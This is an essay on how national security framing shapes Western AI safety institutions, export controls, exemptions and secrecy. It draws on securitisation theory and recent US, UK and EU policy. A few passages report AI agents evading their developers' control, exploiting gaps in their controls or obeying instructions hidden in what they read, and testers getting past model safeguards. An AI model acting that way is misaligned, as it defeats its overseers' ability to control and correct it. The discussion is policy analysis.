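# How national security framing shapes AI safety and export-control policy: exemptions and secrecy in Western states

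## Securitisation theory, export controls and the three kinds of exemption

National security framing, in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), means treating AI safety and trade in AI technology as matters of national defence rather than consumer protection, science or commerce. Western governments have adopted it widely since the early 2020s. It affects who makes decisions about AI, which laws they use, whom they exempt and how much the public learns.

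Both the European Union (EU) and the United States have drawn a line between ordinary AI models and models that need special attention, and the EU drew its line in public. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's guide to *Article 51* explains that the law presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, whose total measures how much computing went into the model). Training runs of that size take planning, so developers should know beforehand that they will cross the line, according to a passage in the Act's preamble cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A developer may still show from a model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, under Commission guidelines that the law blog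 Technology's Legal Edge summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The American threshold is secret. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified, and developers see the results only "as appropriate". Nobody without a security clearance can check whether a model crosses the threshold, whereas a company can check its position under the European rule with arithmetic. There is a respectable case for the secrecy, since a published hacking test could help attackers, or help a developer tune a model to score just under the threshold. Crossing the European threshold brings legal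 duties, while the American order authorises no compulsory licensing and offers developers a voluntary scheme.

Political scientists developed securitisation theory to explain how governments win acceptance for arrangements like the American ones, which are not subject to the usual demands for publicity and debate.

### The Copenhagen model

The theory took shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, hence the name Copenhagen School. Many scholars at the time wanted to extend "security" beyond military matters to poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver objected in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that a word covering everything desirable explains very little, and that calling a problem a security problem suggests an enemy and a defence led by the state. Wæver proposed to study what people accomplish by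 using the word. The philosopher J. L. Austin had observed that some utterances perform an act instead of describing something, such as "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argued that "security" works in the same way, because an official who applies it to a development claims a special right to block that development by whatever means are necessary.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this into a working model in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). To illustrate its parts, suppose a minister tells parliament that a hostile state is about to use AI to shut down the national electricity grid, and asks for the power to ban exports of AI chips overnight, without consultation.

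The minister is the securitising actor. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, observes that anyone can try the role, but it usually falls to people in authority, whose warnings already carry weight. The thing under threat is the referent object, in this case the grid and behind it the country. A referent object needs a recognised claim to survival. It is usually the state, but the 1998 book covers five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), and an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem can also be one. The minister's statement in parliament is a securitising move. It becomes a securitisation only when the audience accepts that the threat is existential and that normal procedure cannot deal with it. The exceptional measure, here the overnight ban, then takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game", in the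 book's phrase.

The same book places every issue on a scale. At one end, politicians ignore it. In the middle, they argue about it, spend money on it and legislate under the ordinary rules. At the far end, they treat it as too urgent for those rules. Desecuritisation moves an issue from the far end back to the middle. The Copenhagen School generally preferred this, though some critics argue that a few problems, above all climate change, deserve emergency treatment.

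In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde counted a security claim as successful once it had enough resonance to justify an emergency measure, even if the government never used one, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field. The audience doesn't have to be the whole public either. The review cites Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament without winning over the public. Roe therefore separates moral support from a formal mandate, and a government may need only the mandate. In export control, the mandate often comes from a statute that legislators passed years earlier, so the people whose agreement matters when a decision is made may be officials in other departments, allied governments or the chip companies themselves. That makes acceptance hard to identify, and critics have long complained that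 the 1998 book has no clear test for it.

Scholars use securitisation theory to study how people come to agree that something is a threat. The theory cannot show whether the grid was ever in danger, since a true warning can securitise an issue as readily as a false one. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments built surveillance programmes and suspended civil rights in response to terrorism. Scholars can use the theory to investigate that difference in treatment.

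This matters for AI because some of the danger is well documented. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, and that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. So calling a chip ban or a classified test "securitised" describes how it won acceptance, and judging whether it was wise requires other evidence.

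Secrecy makes evidence about security threats harder to get. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with broad, human-level ability), suggests that audiences accept abstract threats more easily because they have no experience to judge them by. Security agencies can also classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic programmes, so audiences may be accepting claims they cannot test. The paper also allows that AI could come close to giving one side a decisive military advantage, in which case the technical facts would support the security framing, whatever the public's own experience.

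The Paris School, a rival account, locates security in routine professional work more than in speeches. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) object that the Copenhagen authors attend too closely to the words of politicians and neglect the daily work of security professionals, including police, soldiers, border guards, customs and intelligence officers, and the private companies that serve them. By screening, sorting and keeping records, these professionals decide in practice what counts as dangerous. They don't need the language of emergency, and often talk about preserving a natural order instead. On this view, there may be no exceptional moment, and so no return to normal after it. Balzacq and colleagues argue that when governments use troops against terrorism at home, the boundary between police and military work shifts permanently. A licensing officer who checks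 a chip order against a list of forbidden buyers also does the work of securitisation, without making a speech or addressing an audience.

### AI safety and AI security

Engineers separate safety from security by asking whether anyone intends the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm, for instance from software faults, biased data or badly specified goals, and security as its resilience against deliberate attack, such as theft of the model or poisoning of its training data. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to catch accidental corruption. An intelligent attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender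 then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Safety and security problems call for different tools, but a security failure can become a safety failure, as when a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it.

Policymakers use the words more loosely. Bengio and colleagues put malicious use under "safety", along with malfunctions and broad social effects such as disruption of the labour market. The British government instead put it under "security". In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In a letter explaining the new name to a parliamentary committee chair, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and excluded bias and freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). He also left open the possibility of danger "from the models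 themselves", with no malicious person involved, which is a safety problem by Lin and colleagues' definition.

As a policy term, "AI security" covers harms selected for their severity and their closeness to the work of police, defence and intelligence agencies. This differs from both the engineers' meaning and military defence. Other parts of government can still handle the excluded harms (Kyle assigned bias to other programmes in the same department), but the best-equipped government testers no longer focus on them. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described the change as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

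"National security" is narrower still, and its boundary is hard to draw. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used language models to sort 883 AI policy documents by theme. Its criteria divide cyberattacks between two themes. A document falls under national security if it treats attacks as a strategic matter of hostile states, critical infrastructure and technological sovereignty, and under safety and security if it treats them as an operational risk for developers to manage with tests, audits and incident reports. The models disagreed mainly over which of these two labels a document deserved.

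Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official texts from 2023 to 2025 to find which words appear near "safety" or *anquan* more often than chance would predict. The strongest association was with "health" in EU documents, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary while governing different things. The American result is now dated, since the texts behind it include Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even so, a shared word in two governments' documents is weak evidence of a shared policy.

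### How an export control works

An export control forbids people to send certain things to certain places or buyers without the government's permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods and technology with both civil and military uses. It applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Emailing a controlled design to a colleague abroad counts as an export. American rules also apply to items after their sale and to some products that foreign firms make with American technology, which is why the controls matter so much to allied states.

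A company that wants to sell a computer chip abroad first checks whether the chip is on the list of controlled goods, software and technology kept by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which gives a code and a reason for control for each entry. It then checks the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for one country but not another. Next it checks the end user and the end use. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive few or no American items without a licence, and a seller also needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use an otherwise harmless part in, for example, a missile. For advanced chips, the rules can also depend on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, so that a firm cannot avoid a control by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country.

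Even when an export requires a licence, the company may still qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission in the regulations that anyone who meets its conditions may use without applying. One exception covers tools that an engineer takes abroad for a job and brings home. Otherwise the company must apply for a licence. BIS consults the Departments of State, Energy and Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses. Published policy guides these decisions, with a presumption of approval for some cases and of denial for others. Under ECRA, wilfully violating these rules can bring up to twenty years in prison. European and allied governments use the same basic system, with their own lists and licensing offices.

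The rules on technology also apply inside the country. Suppose an American chip firm employs an engineer from another country on a temporary work visa and shows that engineer controlled design files in a California office. American law treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's home country, meaning the country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence, even though nothing has crossed a border. The firm needs a licence for this "deemed export" if it would have needed one to send the files to that country. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States, recognised refugees or technology that its owner has already published. Because AI companies and chip makers recruit engineers from all over the world, controls on technology also limit who may work on which project.

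### Exemptions and secrecy

People use "exemption" for several legal devices that have little in common beyond the name.

A scope exemption excludes certain bodies or purposes from a law entirely. The AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Scope exemptions are also used outside security. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act excludes models in research and development that have not yet reached the market. Those covered by a scope exemption do not have to apply for it, so no official reviews the case and no record of it need exist.

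A discretionary exemption leaves the rule in place and lets an official release someone from it, case by case or by category. An export licence for one named buyer is the standard example. Licence exceptions are also discretionary exemptions, as is trusted-partner status, by which the US government accepts an organisation for early access to a restricted AI model. Because the official can attach conditions to the permission or withdraw it, the government has leverage over the recipient that a scope exemption does not provide.

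A procedural exemption frees the government itself from its usual duties when it makes a rule. ECRA, for example, exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that normally requires American agencies to give public notice of a proposed rule, invite comments and defend the result in court. BIS may still ask for comments, and sometimes does. Companies must still obey the resulting rules, but they lose the ordinary means of contesting them.

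Of the three kinds of exemption, the procedural one comes closest to the Copenhagen School's idea of politics beyond the rules, because the state claims a release from its own obligations. Discretionary exemptions, which case officers handle through forms, look much more like the routine work that the Paris School studies. One policy can contain both. For example, BIS can write a chip control without public notice and then run it for years through thousands of individual licences.

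Secrecy varies in a similar way, since information can be classified, unpublished or privileged. Classified information, such as the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models, is information that an official has marked under the government's security rules, and an insider who leaks it may go to prison. Unpublished information is information that the government has not released. For example, BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells that company alone that it now needs a licence for a specified transaction. Other firms and the public may never see the letter, though the recipient is usually free to disclose it. Privileged information is protected by a legal privilege, as when a government lawyer advises BIS in a confidential memo on whether a planned control is lawful. Courts will normally respect the privilege, but the agency can waive it.

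More than one of these barriers can apply to the same document. A lawyer's memo about the NSA's threshold would be both classified and privileged, so even if a journalist persuaded the government to declassify it, the government could still withhold it as privileged.

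## How AI safety came to be treated as a national security matter

American officials described AI as a security problem for years before any government renamed an AI institute, though they did not all mean the same thing. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses twenty-five American texts from government bodies, scientific groups and the press. It tags passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counts the codes and checks which appear together.

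The study sorts its results using a distinction between threats and risks. A threat comes from an actor, usually a hostile state, and calls for urgent defence outside the normal rules. A risk is a condition that could lead to harm, and officials manage it with monitoring, precautions and regulation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, used the language of threat. The study counts 696 references to China in the commission's 2019 report. Military codes made up 10.67% of the tags in that report, against 1.60% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Regulation" made up 3.34% of the tags in the report and 20.32% in the order. Scientists mostly warned of danger to humanity, though Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" described China as the threat and the United States as its target.

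Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the threat language to competition between states and the mandates of defence bodies, and the risk language to civilian agencies that already had regulatory tools. They also noticed that the threat texts came mostly from the first Trump administration and the risk texts from Biden's, but they call this inconclusive. Their main comparison, between the commission's report and Biden's order, cannot separate the two explanations because the documents differ in both mandate and administration. Their press sample included only CNN and *The New York Times*. Word counts also cannot show whether anyone accepted the claims, which securitisation requires. The newest texts date from 2024, just before Britain and the United States rebuilt their AI institutes.

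### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence ministers, diplomats and military officers. He formally notified Parliament ten days later, in the written statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He needed no vote because the institute belonged to his own department.

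The speech, which the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, at first follows the Copenhagen model closely. Kyle named what was in danger: "our people, their way of life, and the sovereignty and stability which underpins it". He said that state-backed hackers were using AI to write malicious code. He also cited the institute's tests. In 2024, AI models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tried.

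But Kyle's Munich announcement was a securitising move with hardly any exceptional measures attached. He said the tests would not be a barrier to selling a model in Britain. He told the institute to test models from any country, and said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. This handling of the results was the only part of the announcement that departed from normal openness.

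*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release published the same day, announced that the institute would have a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute's remit would no longer include bias or freedom of speech. It would assess the risks of advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a public-private body that the government had launched three months earlier. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists intelligence agencies, universities and the Foreign Office as members of the laboratory.

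How much of this was new is disputable. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. On their account, the government changed the institute's name and partners more than its research. Kyle's stated reasons were that the public expected such an institute to work on security, and that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Others saw the renaming as diplomatic. Days before, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told the Paris AI summit that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and Politico reported the renaming under a headline about Britain dancing to Vance's tune. The timing is consistent with a diplomatic motive but is only weak evidence of one.

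The institute does not seem to have moved steadily closer to the security services after that. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives growth and better public services as the reasons. The same reorganisation moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for national security risks, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without mentioning defence or crime.

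### The American centre

In the United States, the change began on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a remit made up largely of national security tasks. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he also said that others had practised censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He was addressing the AI industry, for which the centre would be the main point of contact in government.

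CAISI would sign voluntary testing agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and covert influence in adversaries' AI systems, and coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change, saying it kept the old institute's core mission under a new name.

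For its first year the centre did roughly what Lutnick had described. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the new policy. By then it had completed more than forty evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provided versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could see what the models could do without them.

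In June, White House officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements. A national security memo from the same weeks named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre, which continued testing models internally.

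In autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact. By November the centre had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

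The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is a little too broad. The centre no longer publishes reports on how particular models performed, but it still publishes its views on how models should be tested. In October it issued guidance on AI incidents with two security agencies, and NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user.

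### Rivalry with China, misuse and loss of control

The phrase "AI is a national security issue" can mean at least three things, which support different policies. The first is that a rival state, nearly always China, will gain power by building better AI, which is a reason to build faster and deny the rival chips. The second is that hackers, criminals or terrorists will misuse a model, which is a reason to test models and restrict access to the dangerous ones. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, even with no enemy involved. This is a reason for containment, close supervision and perhaps slower development, though people worried mainly about China will resist slowing down.

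Politicians rarely separate these security concerns. At Munich, Kyle presented state-sponsored hackers, AI that could "undermine human control" and the need for democracies to keep their lead in AI as security issues. Liz Kendall, a later technology secretary, made the rivalry argument in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. She warned that countries that fail to master AI risk losing control over their own security and economic future, as Caithness Business reported in *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

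When American officials described AI safety as a national security matter in 2025, they cited rivalry and misuse but not loss of control. A NIST (2026) presentation from March lists five focus areas for the centre, including tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five mentions AI escaping its operators' control.

Neither claim had done much to disturb the administration's hands-off policy before Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Hindustan Times reports that Mythos and similar models threw the policy into disarray. Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been pressing for security to count for more in model testing, and the executive order was a win for them. An order that month against Anthropic itself is part of the history of export restrictions by private letter. White House advisers such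 as David Sacks were on the other side, warning that overzealous testing would slow deployment and hinder innovation, which is similar to the argument that regulation loses the race with China. The administration was therefore divided between the misuse claim and the wish to stay ahead.

This account rests largely on unnamed officials, some of them annoyed with Cairncross, and it partly describes a turf war. The text of the order is better evidence. Its threshold for covered frontier models depends on a model's hacking ability, not on China's progress or the chance of an AI escaping its operators' control. Fear of cyberattack moved the testing of models towards the security agencies.

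Loss of control over AI entered official policy a few months later, after reports of AI systems evading their developers' control. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), both during training and in use. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its remit covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches.

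The October guidance, which NIST wrote with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, draws the clearest official distinction between misuse and loss of control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while an AI agent is the source of an "SI control incident", taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in what it reads, the agencies count the act as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit gaps in their controls.

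The guidance, like the accord, is voluntary, but documents that an intelligence agency helps to write now cover a danger that can arise without a foreign enemy.

### Does security framing lower the bar?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that treating AI safety as a national security matter makes the public less safe. They start from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis. In that field, a risk threshold is the level of danger above which somebody must act. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate the risks and society, through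 its institutions, should decide how much risk to accept.

Nobody has set such a number for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations filled the gap themselves, and that talk of an arms race with China biased their judgement because any delay could then count as a danger to the nation. They add that the companies adopted terms from safety engineering but stripped them of their meaning. A "safety case" used to be a structured argument, with evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Engineers can require that a critical safety function fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. In their safety cases, AI companies claim, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining catastrophe.

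In the last step of the argument, the "self-fulfilling prophecy" of the paper's title, armed forces adopt poorly tested models to stay ahead, and the models introduce weaknesses, such as poisoned training data, that adversaries can exploit. Military standards also influence civilian ones, so the lower standards may spread to policing or energy. The paper's American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was meant to build a framework for evaluating such models. It tested general capabilities instead of applying established military safety standards, and a new unit for "rapid" experimentation replaced it.

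Khlaaf and Myers West make a historical and conceptual argument. They do not measure a threshold before and after officials adopted the security frame, and they hardly could, since by their own account AI never had an agreed threshold to lower. Their history also shows that rivalry with a hostile state does not have to lower standards, because Starr worked out his strict method in the middle of a nuclear arms race. If they are right, the damage came from letting developers decide how much risk was acceptable. Their dismissal of dangerous AI capabilities as speculative has become much harder to defend since Mythos. Their objection to general tests is stronger, because a high benchmark score is little evidence that a model is fit to pick military targets.

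Khlaaf had a more mixed reaction to the British renaming. She welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate the risks of AI in defence, but warned against superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" that would clear systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

People closer to government reply that the threats are real and that civilian offices could not handle them alone. Testing whether a model helps to make a nerve agent requires people who know how nerve agents are made, and some of that knowledge is secret. The American centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from across government take part through a task force on AI and national security. In Britain, the defence laboratory and the cyber security centre supply similar knowledge. Some people who spoke to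 ABC News expected that moving the American centre closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money.

The reply is convincing on skills and facilities, but so far not on money. The American centre still has its $10 million, while the British institute got about eight times as much and has always sat in a civilian ministry with defence partners. In the American case, the expertise also came with less openness, because the White House stopped the public reports just as security officials gained influence over testing. That looks like a choice by particular officials, since the centre had published its findings while doing classified work until June.

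Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also see wider benefits in measures a state takes purely to protect itself. A state that forces its AI companies to block help with biological weapons makes other countries safer too. Tighter security around a model's files, meant to stop Chinese copying, also keeps the model from terrorists. They expect these benefits to disappear if beating the rival becomes the main aim. They would prefer governments to handle most AI risks through ordinary regulation, and they note that rules requiring developers to report test results are already normal for medicines and aircraft.

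### Bias, labour and privacy

The evidence that other harms lost official attention is uneven. It is strongest for bias in Britain, because the government openly dropped the subject from the AI Security Institute's work. In his letter to Parliament, Kyle left bias to schemes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He gave no figures for staff or money, so the letter does not show whether the work shrank or moved. The government has since broken up Kyle's department and published a summary of the changes, which lists new homes for AI strategy, online safety and the institute but none for the work on bias.

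For labour and privacy, the only evidence is an omission. Biden's revoked 2023 order had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy, and Lutnick's list of risks for the new centre mentions none of the three. But his list begins with "such as", so it is not presented as complete, and a testing centre was never the obvious place to study wages or unemployment. The list does show which harms Lutnick thought worth naming.

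Privacy still counts as a national security concern in one respect. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that personal information in the training data of commercial models could help an adversary's military find and track people. This framing makes a leak of personal data a matter for the defence ministry, though the person whose data leaked may have wanted protection from an employer or from the government itself.

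## What kinds of rules the security frame produces

Governments can respond to the same danger with very different legal instruments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and federal officials give the same reasons for testing models before release. The California bill dates from 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policies, so legislators and lobbyists had almost nine months to argue over a public text. The White House instead used an executive order, EO 14409, and the tests under it are secret.

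### Published laws and executive measures

A law passed by a legislature is public and applies to every company that fits its definitions until the legislature changes it. An executive measure relies on powers that officials already hold over exports, government purchasing and secret information, or on a company's consent, and officials can aim it at a single company.

| Instrument | Who decides | Are the criteria public? | Who can challenge a decision | Speed of making and reversing |
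|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission | Yes, in the Act and in guidelines | The developer, in the EU's courts | The Act took over three years; reversal needs a new law |
| Law: California's SB 53 | The legislature sets the duties; the attorney general enforces them | Yes, though incident reports are confidential | The developer, in court; whistleblowers can also sue | Almost nine months; reversal needs a new law |
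| Law: New York's RAISE Act | The legislature sets the duties; state officials enforce them | Yes | The developer, in court | Passed in June 2025, in force from January 2027; reversal needs a new law |
| Law: Illinois's SB 315 | The legislature sets the duties; state officials enforce them | Yes | The developer, in court | Signed in July 2026, in force from January 2027; reversal needs a new law |
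| Executive: presidential orders | The president | Usually, but the tests under an order may be secret | Anyone who can show a legal injury, in court | One signature makes or revokes an order |
| Executive: export licence requirements | BIS, with other departments | Yes for regulations, no for is-informed letters | The company, mostly by appeal inside BIS | Often immediate; BIS can withdraw them without a vote |
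| Executive: procurement designations | The purchasing department, such as the Pentagon | The statute is public; the evidence may not be | The named company, in court | Officials can make or lift one without a vote |
| Executive: voluntary agreements | Officials and the companies that sign | Sometimes | Nobody, since they create no legal duty | About a week for the White House accord; a company can leave at any time |

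A published law can still give officials strong powers of inspection. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, but the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts if the documents do not settle the matter or a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. This access can extend to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American testing centre does similar work, but only by agreement with the companies.

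California's SB 53 also keeps some information from the public, though legislators decided in public what the state would keep secret. The law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models, with penalties of up to $1 million, and lets whistleblowers sue if they suffer retaliation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the public cannot obtain those reports under California's records law, though the state may share them with the federal government. An earlier draft would have made companies publish risk assessments of models that they use only internally. Late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for state officials and cut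 the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law also lets developers redact published documents to protect national security.

New York's law has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and the Illinois law adds compulsory independent audits every year from 2028.

Officials who treat AI as a security matter have practical reasons to prefer executive measures. Existing statutes on exports and purchasing let them act without a new vote, and a legislature would find it awkward to enact a threshold that most of its members could not read. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements from May 2026 to put eight companies' AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, followed in June by Executive Order 14409 and the directive itself, none of which Congress voted on.

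Security does not fully explain the reliance on executive orders, since presidents also use them on unrelated subjects and Congress has passed no general AI law. Orders are quick to issue but may not last. Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, while a state law can stay in force after the governor who signed it leaves office.

### Security as a reason for rules and against them

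The security frame can loosen some rules while tightening others. In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which treats winning the AI race as a national security imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and for stronger enforcement of export controls on AI chips. These two policies are consistent if the aim is to stay ahead of China.

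They fit less well when the controls fall on American companies. The chip rules cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observes that the White House, despite its commitment to deregulation, has readily taken a regulatory approach to Anthropic, which refused to remove protections from its technology. For example, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

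The argument against regulation has mostly concerned state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban. In December 2025 President Trump pursued the same goal by executive order, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

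*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that this fails even as a security strategy, because if every country drops its safeguards to get ahead, all of them are exposed to the same dangerous systems, much as mutually assured destruction leaves both nuclear powers exposed to each other's missiles.

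Abiri's evidence that companies promote this belief comes largely from their responses to the government's March 2025 request for advice on the Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and said this would protect national security and let innovation thrive. Abiri also quotes Amazon, and Anthropic's request that the government remove "regulatory and procedural barriers" to rapid deployment.

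The submissions were less uniform than this suggests. Anthropic also wrote that developers should be "required to test" their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, according to *What AI companies want from Trump*, a survey of the same documents by the newsletter Transformer. The company asked for tighter export controls on chips and new controls on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google wanted industry protocols and voluntary evaluations. Both companies appealed to national security, so the appeal alone does not show whether a company wants more rules or fewer.

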